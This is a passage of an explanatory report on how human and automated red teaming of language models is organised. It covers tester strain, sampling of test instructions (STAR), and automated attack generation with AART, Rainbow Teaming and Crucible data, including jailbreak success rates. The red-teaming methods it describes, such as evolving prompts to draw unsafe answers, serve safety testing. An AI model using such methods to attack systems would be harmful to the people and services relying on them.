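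Good-enough work could also harm a red team more than a survey, even if testers do it no more often than respondents. A survey usually estimates an average, so a few careless respondents among a thousand have little effect on the result. A red team may depend on one unusual attack, which a tester who settles for good-enough work could miss.

Survey methods transfer to red teaming better than survey numbers do. Shuffling the order of items, which let Jeong and colleagues measure the decline, takes almost no effort, so organisers can use it in ordinary exercises as well as in experiments like the railway's. Without shuffling, a system may look safer on whichever harm always comes last simply because testers were tired when they reached it.

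The three-form design may suit red teaming better than it suits surveys. The developer with 20 safety rules could have every tester attack the same five rules, plus two of three further sets of five, so each tester would have to learn 15 rules instead of 20. The design gives little information about links between the rotated sets, but this weakness matters less in red teaming because a developer rarely needs to know whether the people who break one rule also tend to break another. The developer could also compare testers' skill on the five common rules, where differences in success would not come from some testers having easier rules.

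Filling in missing results is much riskier. A respondent who never saw the question about vegetables still has a diet, and their answer about fruit gives some evidence of it. A statistical model could predict an untested cell's failure rate from similar cells in the same way, but it would tend to miss a failure that occurs only in that cell. The developer should leave untested cells blank in the results.

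## What testers report about emotional strain

Some instructions require a tester to think of something vile, ask for it and count it as a success when the system produces it. The railway, for instance, might want to know whether its assistant will write racist abuse about a ticket inspector. An annotator reads the abuse only after it has been written, but Ruth first has to imagine a passenger who would want it, find the words that passenger would use and keep pushing when the assistant refuses. Then she has to read the result closely enough to judge how bad it is.

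Preparing for such attacks can add to the exposure. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) quotes a red teamer who read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language. Gillespie and colleagues note that testers sometimes play a vulnerable user instead, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice.

Psychologists use the term moral injury for the distress people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Much of the research concerns soldiers, whose actions had real victims. Ruth knows she is sending her requests to a machine, so the question is whether pretending alone can hurt her.

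### What the idea of interactional labor rests on

*When Testing AI Tests Us* divides a tester's interactional labor into four steps: playing a malicious user, anticipating harms, documenting them and starting again. The paper compares these steps with the work of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. Some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas, and in one survey of 188 moderators, 93% had moderate to severe distress. Strain in red teamers is therefore plausible, but their amount of exposure differs from that of moderators, who may screen thousands of images or videos a day. A tester working at STAR's pace holds about five conversations an hour.

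The claim that taking part is worse than watching relies partly on studies of US veterans. Those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers controlled for how much violence they had seen. A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is closer to red teaming. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. However, the experiment gave participants an imaginary person to hurt, and there is no such victim in the conversation when a chatbot writes an insult on request.

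*When Testing AI Tests Us* contains no new data on red teamers. Its direct evidence comes from *AURA* and a newspaper article by two people who had done the work. The paper says red teamers report nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. However, Zhang and colleagues surveyed red teamers together with moderators and data labellers, and found that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare in the whole group. *When Testing AI Tests Us* also mentions positive reports from Anthropic's red teamers, but the well-being survey in that exercise covered the reviewers, not the attackers.

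### A measured exercise with 20 testers

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how people felt before and after the KAIST red-teaming exercise that supplied cards with strategy hints. The 20 testers were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, which some Koreans disparage as *jibangdae*. They tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT repeat the stereotype that people from these universities are inferior.

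Each session lasted 120 to 150 minutes and paid $38. After 20 minutes of training, testers filled in questionnaires, attacked a chatbot for 45 minutes and filled in the questionnaires again. A guided meditation and an interview followed, so testers gave their second set of answers before they had time to recover. Together they made 82 attempts, an average of one per tester every 11 minutes, and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

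| What the questionnaires measured | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem as a member of the group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | – | 0.708 |

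The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of testers became more distressed. The first three results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for six comparisons, but the fall in group esteem would not. On the group esteem measure, testers felt less worthy as members of the group and thought others valued the group less. Their own opinion of the group and its importance to their identity did not clearly change.

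Kim and colleagues suggest that testers may have protected their personal self-esteem, but the study was too small to show that self-esteem held steady. With 20 people, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size was about 0.66 or larger.

At the end, testers also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. On a scale from 1 to 10, they averaged 8.4 for effort, 7.0 for mental demand, 6.5 for their own performance, 5.75 for frustration, 5.45 for time pressure and 4.05 for physical demand. The scores suggest hard work, but there was no second task to compare them with. Testers who reported more frustration had larger increases in negative feelings, with a correlation of 0.54. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

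Five of the 20 testers had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Reactions among the testers included a pounding heart, shame, fear for the future and acceptance of what the chatbot wrote about them. Yet 14 said the 45-minute session was too short, and only one asked to stop early. An organiser who set the session's length by testers' enthusiasm would probably have made it longer.

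Some testers felt both proud and hurt when an attack succeeded, and refusals could be both disappointing and comforting. One tester never succeeded but still felt ashamed of having to present himself as inferior while trying to get the answer he wanted. A safer chatbot would therefore not remove all the strain, because part of it comes from writing the attack.

Testers also described benefits in the interviews. They said they felt competent, had learned how easily a chatbot can be swayed and wanted to protect others from biased answers. Most were willing to take part again. Kim and colleagues conclude that red teaming strengthened testers' sense of agency, but no questionnaire measured agency, and the score for positive feelings did not rise. The team that had taught testers why red teaming matters also ran the interviews, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

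Because the study had no control group, its results cannot separate the effect of playing an attacker from the effects of reading insults about one's own university or answering questions about stigma twice. A second group could read the first group's transcripts without writing any attacks. If the readers became just as distressed, the idea of interactional labor would have much less support.

The selection of testers also makes the results hard to generalise. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven with possible trauma symptoms, which probably made the average reaction milder. They also asked applicants to describe bad experiences with the stereotype, which may have made the average reaction stronger. The researchers did not follow up with the testers, so we don't know how long the distress lasted.

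### What people who do the work describe

For *AURA*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people with regular jobs in content work (moderation, data labelling and red teaming) in mid-2023. Only nine did any red teaming, and five of those also did other content work. The red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with such content and 1.5 hours at a stretch, compared with 3.5 hours at a stretch for the whole group. Across all 67, people with more weekly hours slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those with longer unbroken stretches (0.43). These figures are consistent with exposure harming sleep, but a stressful employer could cause both long hours and poor sleep.

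The researchers also interviewed 22 content workers, including seven red teamers, and report that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. When 14 people later discussed the findings in workshops, moral injury was among the three problems they agreed with least. This is weak evidence against moral injury among testers, because only one participant identified as an AI tester and the others mostly moderated, labelled or designed content.

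For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said staff had to look after their own mental health. Some testers also came under pressure from colleagues. In one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. One boss hinted that the defenders should win, and in another case leaders ordered testers to stop their attacks after they had found a serious flaw. Breaks and counselling do little to relieve this kind of pressure, which reduces coverage even when testers feel well.

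Worry about AI itself may be another source of strain. Lee Won-ji's article *Are We Making a Monster?* (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, relays a *Financial Times* report that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave because of mental difficulties. The institute tests advanced models and also does other research, so the people on leave may not have been red teamers.

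### How strain could leave gaps in coverage

A distressed tester can refuse a topic, work shorter hours or quit, all of which reduce the number of attempts. Majumdar and colleagues write that psychological harm can lower productivity, but they cite other work for this claim and did not measure the effect themselves.

Suppose the developer with 20 safety rules wants a team of 20 to make 30 attempts in each cell. If 12 testers opt out of one rule and the other eight do only their usual share, each cell under that rule gets 12 attempts. If none of the 12 produces a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%, compared with about 10% after 30 attempts without a failure. If the eight make up the shortfall, each does two and a half times their usual share of the work their colleagues refused.

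One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that a male colleague had quit after testing AI-generated pornography, which he felt had damaged his sex life. She said managers then moved other men off the task and gave it to women, whom they considered less likely to leave. The team may have maintained its test coverage, but only because the women took on the exposure. This is one person's account of one team, and the study did not measure turnover.

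Kim and colleagues measured a rise in distress but not its effect on coverage. One tester stopped ten minutes early, which reduced the team's planned testing time by about 1%, but they don't report why. Testers had little reason to leave a single paid 45-minute session, so the study can't show what would happen over weeks.

Avoidance would be harder to detect if a tester stayed on an upsetting topic but asked only for mild examples, because the organiser would still count the cell as tested. Kim, Zhang and Ren and their colleagues did not measure this. An organiser could ask annotators to rate the severity of each request, then check whether testers asked for milder material after reporting more distress.

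Strain might also change how testers judge replies. Some testers in Kim and colleagues' study forced themselves to mark upsetting replies as safe because the replies used statistics. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful material can cloud judgment. If so, a strained team could record fewer failures from the same number of attempts. The risk also applies to annotators, and Feffer and colleagues warn that people who review machine-generated attacks face similar exposure.

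### Which protections have evidence behind them

Opt-outs help only if testers know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped, but Gillespie and colleagues note that company employees may not be able to turn down a red-teaming request. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes task designers who have no standard guidance on warning crowdworkers. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), 15 task designers, 11 workers and three platform representatives had conflicting expectations, including about how specific a warning should be. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes an exercise in which organisers warned students in person and gave them a list of sources of psychological help. These studies can guide the design of warnings and opt-outs, but they don't show how much distress either prevents.

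*When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends varying testers' assignments, an idea it takes from research on social workers who lost compassion through repetitive cases. Moving a tester from hate speech to self-harm adds variety but may not reduce exposure to distressing material at all. Rotation to harmless material does reduce exposure, and the link between hours and sleep in *AURA* gives some support for it. Handovers take the most time in long searches. Experiments on short breaks in crowdwork are of little help here because their tasks were dull rather than distressing.

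The evidence for peer support is better, though most of it comes from moderators. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Moderators with access to mental health services were also less distressed, but those who used the services were not clearly better off. The services may still help, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help. Distressed people may also withdraw from colleagues, which would make talking look more helpful than it is.

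Peer support has some backing from red teamers too. One told Zhang and colleagues that group therapy helped because others had similar experiences. However, a person interviewed by Ren and colleagues felt responsible for adding to coworkers' suffering. All nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five used it. Gillespie and colleagues warn that unused services don't prove that nobody needs them, since stigma or fear for their jobs can keep people away.

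Actors step out of a role by deliberately marking the difference between themselves and the character, then talking about the experience with others. For testers, *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests using separate computer profiles and chat applications for red teaming, and thinking of the malicious user as another person. These steps take little effort, but the argument for them comes from theatre. Kim and colleagues offered everyone meditation but did not repeat the questionnaires afterwards, so their study can't show whether it helped.

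A trial could randomly assign testers to a stepping-out routine or an ordinary rest of the same length, then measure their distress again. It would need about 128 testers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Researchers should also measure distress the next morning, because a routine that calms testers for ten minutes may not help them sleep.

Ready-made prompts also create distance. A red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that using them was reassuring because someone else had come up with the words. This is only one person's experience, and the tester still has to read the reply. Relying only on prepared prompts would also give up a human tester's ability to adapt.

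## Sampling instructions to direct human effort

An organiser can choose what testers attack without writing the attacks for them. The railway could give Ruth a harm, a kind of traveller and a situation, and let her plan and write the conversation. If a computer picks those three values at random, ten testers will no longer all try the missed connection because it came to mind first. Instruction sampling therefore uses human skill that is lost with ready-made prompts, but it gives testers less freedom and more to keep in mind.

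### From a grid to a task

The organiser starts by listing the parameters and their possible values, as the railway has already done for its grid. Each value should be something a tester can act on, and should leave evidence that an annotator can check. "Has missed a connection" meets both requirements, while "feels impatient" probably doesn't.

Next, the organiser removes combinations that make no sense, such as a traveller who has lost a ticket they never bought. Removing only impossible combinations is safer, because an odd one, such as dangerous medical advice in a bedtime story, may be the one that gets past a safeguard.

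Removing combinations can skew the draw. Suppose the developer with 20 safety rules finds that one rule makes sense for only six of the 18 target groups. If the computer draws a rule and a group together and redraws both whenever they don't fit, that rule will come up in 1.7% of tasks instead of 5%. The computer should draw the rule first and then pick from the groups that fit it.

The developer can draw values at random or work through a balanced list. If 100 testers do 30 tasks each, or 3,000 in all, each of the 360 pairings of a rule with a group gets about eight attempts on average. With random draws, about 12 pairings would get three or fewer, while a balanced list gives every pairing eight or nine. The developer should balance the combinations it most wants to compare and can leave the rest to chance.

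The computer then puts the values into a template:

> Get the assistant to **[harm]**. Write as **[kind of traveller]** who **[situation]**.

Ruth's instruction had this form, but only three of its eight requirements came from the grid. The others, such as the word limit, would be the same for every tester. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a tester has to keep in mind.

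The developer could assign each tester every rule once and ten of the rules a second time, in shuffled order. Otherwise a rule might look weak only because the best testers attacked it. If a tester declines a topic, the software should offer another task and log the refusal, so that the developer knows why some combinations have fewer attempts.

Finally, the developer records the assigned values with each attempt and compares failure rates between values. Testers will sometimes drift from their instructions, and what they did instead is worth recording, but the main comparison should use the assigned values. Suppose testers who fail to break a difficult rule switch to an easier one. If the developer sorted attempts by the rule actually tested last, mostly successful attempts would remain under the difficult rule, and it would look easier to break than it is.

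### How STAR used the method

AART, a 2023 method in which a model writes the attacks, used parameterised instructions. In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues applied the idea to human testers of a proprietary chatbot. Each instruction covered up to five things: a rule to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), a use case, a topic and, for hate speech and stereotypes only, a target group. Testers chose the topic, with optional random suggestions, and the computer set the rest. When told to push hardest, testers could beg, threaten, persuade or trick the chatbot.

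The 225 testers averaged about 37 conversations and seven hours each. They were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush. Annotation took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the testing, so an organiser who budgets only for testers would leave out about half the work. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings, and a third person gave an opinion if the ratings differed by at least two points.

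The target groups were four racial groups, three gender groups and eight combinations of the two, such as Black women. Attempts were spread fairly evenly across them, except that non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men received fewer than planned because of recruitment problems. Members of each group were supposed to judge the attacks on that group, but only 1.9% of the participants, or about six people, identified as non-binary. An organiser can sample any number of instructions about a group but still has to recruit enough of its members to judge the results.

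Weidinger and colleagues also had group members carry out half the attacks on their own group, in case they knew the relevant stereotypes better. This made no clear difference. Group members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, and outsiders did so in 29%. The model broke at least one rule in 41% of group members' attempts and 35% of outsiders'. Evidently some attacks made the model break rules the testers had not targeted, which the organisers learned because the form also asked about other rules.

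Combining race and gender revealed a pattern that separate tests would have missed. The researchers compared two statistical models of when the chatbot failed. The simpler one was

log-odds of failure = constant + effect of race + effect of gender

and the other added a separate effect for each combination. The second model fitted better for both hate speech (p = 0.004) and stereotypes (p = 0.016), although no race or gender stood out on its own. In exploratory tests, the chatbot was more likely to produce hate and stereotypes about some groups of non-White women, but not about others.

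This result is harder to interpret because the researchers matched annotators to groups. Annotators marked 45% of attacks on their own group as failures, while outsiders marked 39% in the paper's main table and 30% in its text. If Black women judge more strictly than White men, say, the chatbot could seem to treat the two groups differently even if its answers were equally bad. The researchers collected at least one outsider's judgment for 41% of these conversations, so they could check whether the pattern holds when the same people judge every group.

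### Where the limit of five comes from

Weidinger and colleagues write that they used at most five parameters per instruction to limit testers' cognitive load. They did not compare five with three or seven. They kept target groups simple partly for the same reason, and partly because more combinations would have left fewer attempts for each, making differences between groups harder to detect.

Five parameters may have been easier to handle than it sounds. Most rules had no target group, so testers usually had only four. They had to choose the topic themselves, which probably made it easy to remember, and a high level of adversariality lifted restrictions. But testers also had duties that were not parameters, such as noting whether the chatbot had broken other rules and which groups the conversation had mentioned. Ruth's instruction, with three parameters and eight requirements, may well have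 been harder to handle.

Prompts can make creative writing take longer. In *Directed Diversity*, Cox, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 250 crowdworkers to write short messages encouraging people to exercise. A message took 44.1 seconds without a prompt. Showing the writer one phrase for inspiration added 21.6 seconds, and showing three phrases instead of one added a further 11.9 seconds. Unlike these writers, who could ignore an unhelpful phrase, a tester must follow every parameter to complete the task.

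A developer could test the limit during an ordinary exercise by leaving the use case out of a random half of the instructions. Annotators would check how often testers kept to the assigned rule and level of adversariality. If testers did so less often when they were also assigned a use case, the extra parameter would be making the instructions harder to follow. Attack success rates would be a poor measure, because testers without an assigned use case can pick whichever makes the attack easiest. With 1,500 independent attempts in each half, the developer would probably detect a drop in adherence from 90% to 86%.

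### What 3,000 attempts can answer

The developer's 3,000 attempts are fewer than half the 6,480 cells in the grid, but each one counts towards a rule, a level, a use case and a group. The developer can therefore use the data to estimate results well for each of these categories separately, but not for the individual cells that were never tested.

| Failure rate for | Attempts behind it | Margin of error if 20% fail | Highest plausible rate if none fail |
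|---|---|---|---|
| One level of adversariality | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.3% |
| One use case | 500 | ±3.5 points | 0.6% |
| One target group | 167 | ±6.1 points | 1.8% |
| One rule | 150 | ±6.4 points | 2% |
| One rule at one level | 50 | ±11 points | 6% |
| One rule with one group | 8 | ±27 points | 30% |
| One cell | Fewer than 1 | – | – |

These figures assume independent attempts, so the real margins would be somewhat wider. Even so, the developer could find out whether pushing harder works and which use cases are riskiest. It could also identify the weakest rules, as long as the differences are large. Two rules with failure rates around 20% have to differ by about nine percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Twenty rules also make 190 pairs to compare, and even if all the rules were equally weak, nine or ten pairs would appear to differ by chance. The developer should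 either set a stricter threshold or decide beforehand which rules to compare.

Testing whether one factor's effect depends on another takes many more attempts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether pushing harder matters more when testers ask for a story than when they look up facts, and has 400 attempts split evenly across the four combinations. The developer can estimate the overall effect of pushing harder by comparing 200 aggressive attempts with 200 gentle ones. To see whether the effect differs between the two use cases, the developer has to estimate it separately for each, comparing 100 attempts with 100, and then subtract one estimate from the other. This doubles the standard error, and bringing it back to its original size takes four times as many attempts, or 1,600. Developers therefore have good reason to pick a few combinations in advance, as Weidinger and colleagues did with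 race and gender.

### More control, but not wider coverage

Weidinger and colleagues judged how widely STAR's conversations spread by comparing them with those from the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises. They placed the conversations on a map, with similar ones close together, and divided it into 20 themes. In the text, they describe "low clustering" in STAR compared with the others, but in the map's caption they describe coverage and clustering as similar.

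The published counts support the caption more than the text. One measure of how widely conversations spread is 1/Σp², where each p is the share of conversations in one theme. It equals 20 if the conversations are spread evenly over all 20 themes, and 1 if they all fall in a single theme. STAR scores 7.4, Anthropic's exercise 8.3 and DEF CON 10.3, so STAR's conversations were, if anything, more concentrated. DEF CON's higher score may be partly an artefact, because it tested eight models and the map can reflect differences in how models write.

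STAR shows that instructions control where testers direct their effort. The two themes about gender and racial bias accounted for 42% of its conversations, compared with 6% in Anthropic's exercise and 3% at DEF CON. STAR's instructions deliberately targeted those harms. But the three exercises used different models, testers and rules, and nobody ran STAR both with and without sampled instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from sampling.

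*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), an earlier DeepMind study, made a fairer comparison. In 538 conversations, testers tried to make a chatbot break one specific rule about harm. In another 540, testers tried to get any harmful statement, with all the specific rules listed as examples. Other people then judged every conversation against every rule, with each person checking at most five rules per conversation "to avoid fatigue". The researchers did not test this limit of five either.

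Testers who aimed at a specific rule were more likely to break it than testers who could aim at anything, especially for rules such as the one against financial advice. Testers with a free choice seldom seemed to think of that rule, even though it was on their list. Listing harms in the instructions is therefore not enough to get all of them tested.

Naming specific rules also helped raters agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any of the specific rules and 0.37 on whether it had been harmful in general.

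However, random prompts do not necessarily make people's ideas more varied. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, some crowdworkers wrote messages from phrases a computer had drawn at random, and others from phrases it had chosen to be as different from each other as possible. When other crowdworkers compared the messages, those written from random phrases were as repetitive as those written with no prompt, and only the phrases chosen to differ made messages more varied. The phrases came from articles and forum posts about health, so many random ones were probably much alike. A grid with 20 distinct rules is less likely to have this problem, but one with five nearly identical kinds of traveller could produce five versions of the same attack.

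### How the wording changes the result

Two organisers could sample the same harm to test on the same system and still describe it to their testers in very different ways. In their review of 228 works, Feffer and colleagues identified 13 ways red-teaming exercises and their instructions vary, including length, how narrowly they define the topic, whether they give examples and what they forbid. Some instructions never explain what counts as harmful, while others list and define categories of harm.

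The simulation by Feffer and colleagues, which used AI models as attackers, shows how much the specificity of instructions can matter. It tested 45 versions of the instructions, combining five original texts with three kinds of harm and three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the narrower one named loss of life, and the most specific one also asked for instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and a judge model decided which had succeeded.

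| Kind of harm | Broad | Narrower | With a specific example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More specific instructions did worse for two of the harms, but the most specific version did best for the third. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow target helps the attacker focus but can also trigger a refusal or leave too little room to search. The results may simply reflect which targets were chosen, since each kind of harm had only one specific example and most models learn to refuse requests for ricin. An organiser who is unsure how specific to be could make specificity another parameter and draw it at random.

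Attacks succeeded less often when the instruction defined the harm (15.1%) than when it did not (18.7%), but this finding has the same weakness as the one on examples. Only two of the five original texts contained definitions, and only two contained examples. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the simulation with a stronger attacking model, neither effect was statistically significant when the analysis controlled for other differences between the five texts (p = 0.18 for definitions and 0.08 for examples). Both were highly significant without that control, but then a difference in, say, tone could appear as an effect of definitions.

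The raw rates also oversimplify the effect of length, because short instructions did better than long ones after the researchers adjusted for the other differences. People may respond to instructions differently from AI attackers. A definition that makes a model refuse might help a human tester understand the task, and Glaese and colleagues' results on agreement suggest that annotators benefit when the harm is specific.

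The simulation shows that a success rate means little unless readers know which instructions produced it. Averaged over the three levels of specificity, attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time for physical harm and 19.8% for psychological harm. An exercise that devoted 80% of its attempts to physical harm and the rest to psychological harm would have an overall success rate of 14.7%, while one with the opposite mix would have a rate of 18.5% for the same models. If an organiser publishes the success rate for each harm and how often the computer drew that harm, readers can recalculate the total for any mix.

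Publishing the template and the method of drawing values would also let another team repeat the exercise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have questioned whether red teaming can produce reproducible results. Weidinger and colleagues argue that similar parameterised instructions make separate exercises easier to compare. The second team would still have different testers, but it would know what the first team's testers were trying to do.

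### Leaving room for judgment

*Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) describes five levels of freedom for software testers, from a tester who receives only the product to one who follows written steps with the test data supplied. STAR's instructions would fall in the middle, because they set a goal and some restrictions but no steps.

The researchers discussed these levels with 20 practitioners at four Swedish companies. The practitioners thought that freer testing was better at uncovering unknown defects and kept testers motivated, but made coverage hard to trace and defects hard to reproduce. They also said that inexperienced testers could get lost without a script. These are the opinions of people who had not worked at every level. An experiment published in 2007 found no significant difference in how efficiently testers detected defects with and without prepared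 test cases, although those with prepared cases filed more false reports.

In at least 19 of the conversations where red teamers could choose any target (about 3.5%), Glaese and colleagues found harms that none of their specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Testers with a specific target can also find something new, but they have less reason to look for it.

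If the developer leaves 600 of its 3,000 tasks free, about 21 conversations would reveal new harms at the same rate, though several might reveal the same one. The rest of the exercise would be only slightly less precise. Each rule would get 120 sampled attempts instead of 150, which widens the margin of error from 6.4 points to 7.2.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that fixed parameters could make it harder for experts to use their knowledge, and suggest that experts treat the instructions as starting points. This is sensible, but it weakens the control sampling provides. If an expert receives "low adversariality, looking up facts" and ends up threatening the chatbot in the middle of a story, the assigned values no longer describe the attempt. An annotator would have to record what the expert did, and the developer should exclude such attempts from comparisons between parameters.

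The same applies when a tester wants to pursue something odd. Ruth might notice that the assistant becomes careless whenever she mentions a form, just as the computer gives her a new harm and traveller. She should be able to ask for extra time to follow the lead, but the railway should count those attempts separately. She chose them after seeing a weakness, so including them would inflate the failure rate. A new assignment every 11.6 minutes would make it nearly impossible to find a universal jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours. For that search, an organiser could still sample the harm, but the expert should decide everything else.

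## Using models to generate instructions and attacks

Even when Ruth draws values from a grid, she still has to plan and hold every conversation. Models can take over more of that work, and which human limits this relieves depends on how much they do.

An ordinary program that fills templates for testers, as in STAR, helps with coverage but saves no time and adds to cognitive load.

A model can also suggest values and scenarios that nobody has listed. For the railway, it might add a traveller who booked through another company, or one whose child's ticket has the wrong date. This helps organisers who have run out of ideas and testers who keep returning to the missed connection. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool of this kind for people who write a chatbot's instructions. A model proposes test messages, including some that the instructions don't clearly cover,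 and the person marks each wrong reply and briefly explains what is wrong with it. The model then writes similar messages for the person to label. In a study, 16 participants built larger test sets with the tool than with a baseline version. The tool reduces the work of inventing messages, but people still have to read and judge the replies.

With full automation, a model holds the conversation as well. It can make thousands of attempts overnight, which relieves fatigue and the shortage of hours, and it spares people the strain of writing attacks, such as having to play a harasser. People still have to decide what to test and read at least some of the results, and if the model's attacks often succeed, much of that reading will be unpleasant. Organisers also can't simply give a model the instructions they wrote for people. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human testers tend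 to be long and specific to one domain, while those for models more often target harm in general.

### Building lists with AART

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google method that uses models both to list what to test and to write the attacks. Developers decide which dimensions matter, such as harms or regions, and a model lists values for each. The developers edit the lists and decide how many prompts they want for each value. A program then draws combinations of these values, and a model writes prompts to fit them.

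The researchers demonstrated this on an imaginary writing assistant with users around the world. A model listed 70 dangerous or harmful activities, 74 kinds of text and 26 regions. For each activity, the program twice picked three kinds of text and three regions at random and had the model write a batch of prompts. The lists allow 134,680 combinations of one activity, one kind of text and one region. If each prompt fitted one combination, the resulting 3,269 prompts could cover at most 2.4% of them.

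The researchers did not edit the lists for the demonstration, and the errors that remain show why editing matters. The list of harmful activities includes circuses and horse racing, and it has separate entries for "kidnapping" and "kidnappings". One of the 74 entries in the list of kinds of text is a sentence in which the model introduces further examples. The regions include both Europe and Southern Europe, which overlap. A team that reported its coverage of this grid would count some cells twice and include others that make no sense.

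Radharapu and colleagues measured coverage by counting keywords from the lists. Region names appeared about 41 times per 100 AART prompts, compared with 1.6 times per 100 attempts in Anthropic's exercise. This gap suggests that old data may not suit a new product. Nobody had asked Anthropic's crowdworkers to mention regions, so the difference is not evidence that models have more ideas than people.

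Random draws did not produce an even spread either. Five regions accounted for 53% of the region names, and 13 kinds of text appeared in only one prompt each. The researchers read 120 prompts themselves and judged 92.5% usable, but only 85% asked for a listed kind of text in a sensible way. These figures describe the prompts, not how often a model failed on them.

### Searching a grid with Rainbow Teaming

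Unlike AART, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses the system's answers to guide its search for prompts. Its main experiment uses a grid that combines ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack, and each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far.

In each round, a program picks a stored prompt at random and a different target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell. The program discards about 24% of the new versions because they are too similar to the old ones. Otherwise, the system under test answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program stores whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer in the cell.

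An attack that works for one harm may need only small changes to work for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this on trivia questions that a model gets wrong. Reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when a model wrote each question from scratch.

After 2,000 attempts against each of four small chat models, between 92% and 98% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe answers. These percentages exclude the attempts that weren't stored, so they can't be compared with the 35% success rate that Anthropic's crowdworkers reported.

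The researchers then trained one of the models to refuse such attacks. Its failure rate on 300 attacks kept out of its training fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search on the retrained model, 39% of the new stored prompts succeeded. A developer who retests a repaired system only with attacks similar to those it was trained on could therefore think it much safer than it is.

### Success rates

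*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed early on how many failures a model could find. The DeepMind researchers had a model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. A person would need 154 hours to read those replies at 30 seconds each. The researchers also rewarded the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies, and one version succeeded more than 40% of the time.

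The largest comparison of people and automation is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site run by the security company Dreadnode, where people attack chatbots in set challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on some of them only one or two people had used automation.

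Part of that advantage probably comes from the number of attempts, which averaged 472.5 in automated sessions and eight in manual ones. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 8% with eight attempts and 99% with 472. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to a Llama model 50 times each, without any special attack, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a somewhat different judge, had reported 88% for its best specialised attack on the same model.

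Users also chose whether to automate. Those who did could program and had probably committed more time to the challenge, so they might have done better by hand too. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from timing and content who used automation, and acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

Averages can also understate what the best human testers can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners and some people who submit the same thing repeatedly. A developer worried about skilled attackers should compare the attack-generating model with its best human testers, not the average one.

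Most of the newest results cover what models can do alone. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports a system that wrote 1,500 attacks on an AI agent. About 20% of the attacks that came from the agent's surroundings succeeded, and 46% of those that came from its internal state did. No human testers attacked the same agent for comparison.

### Time

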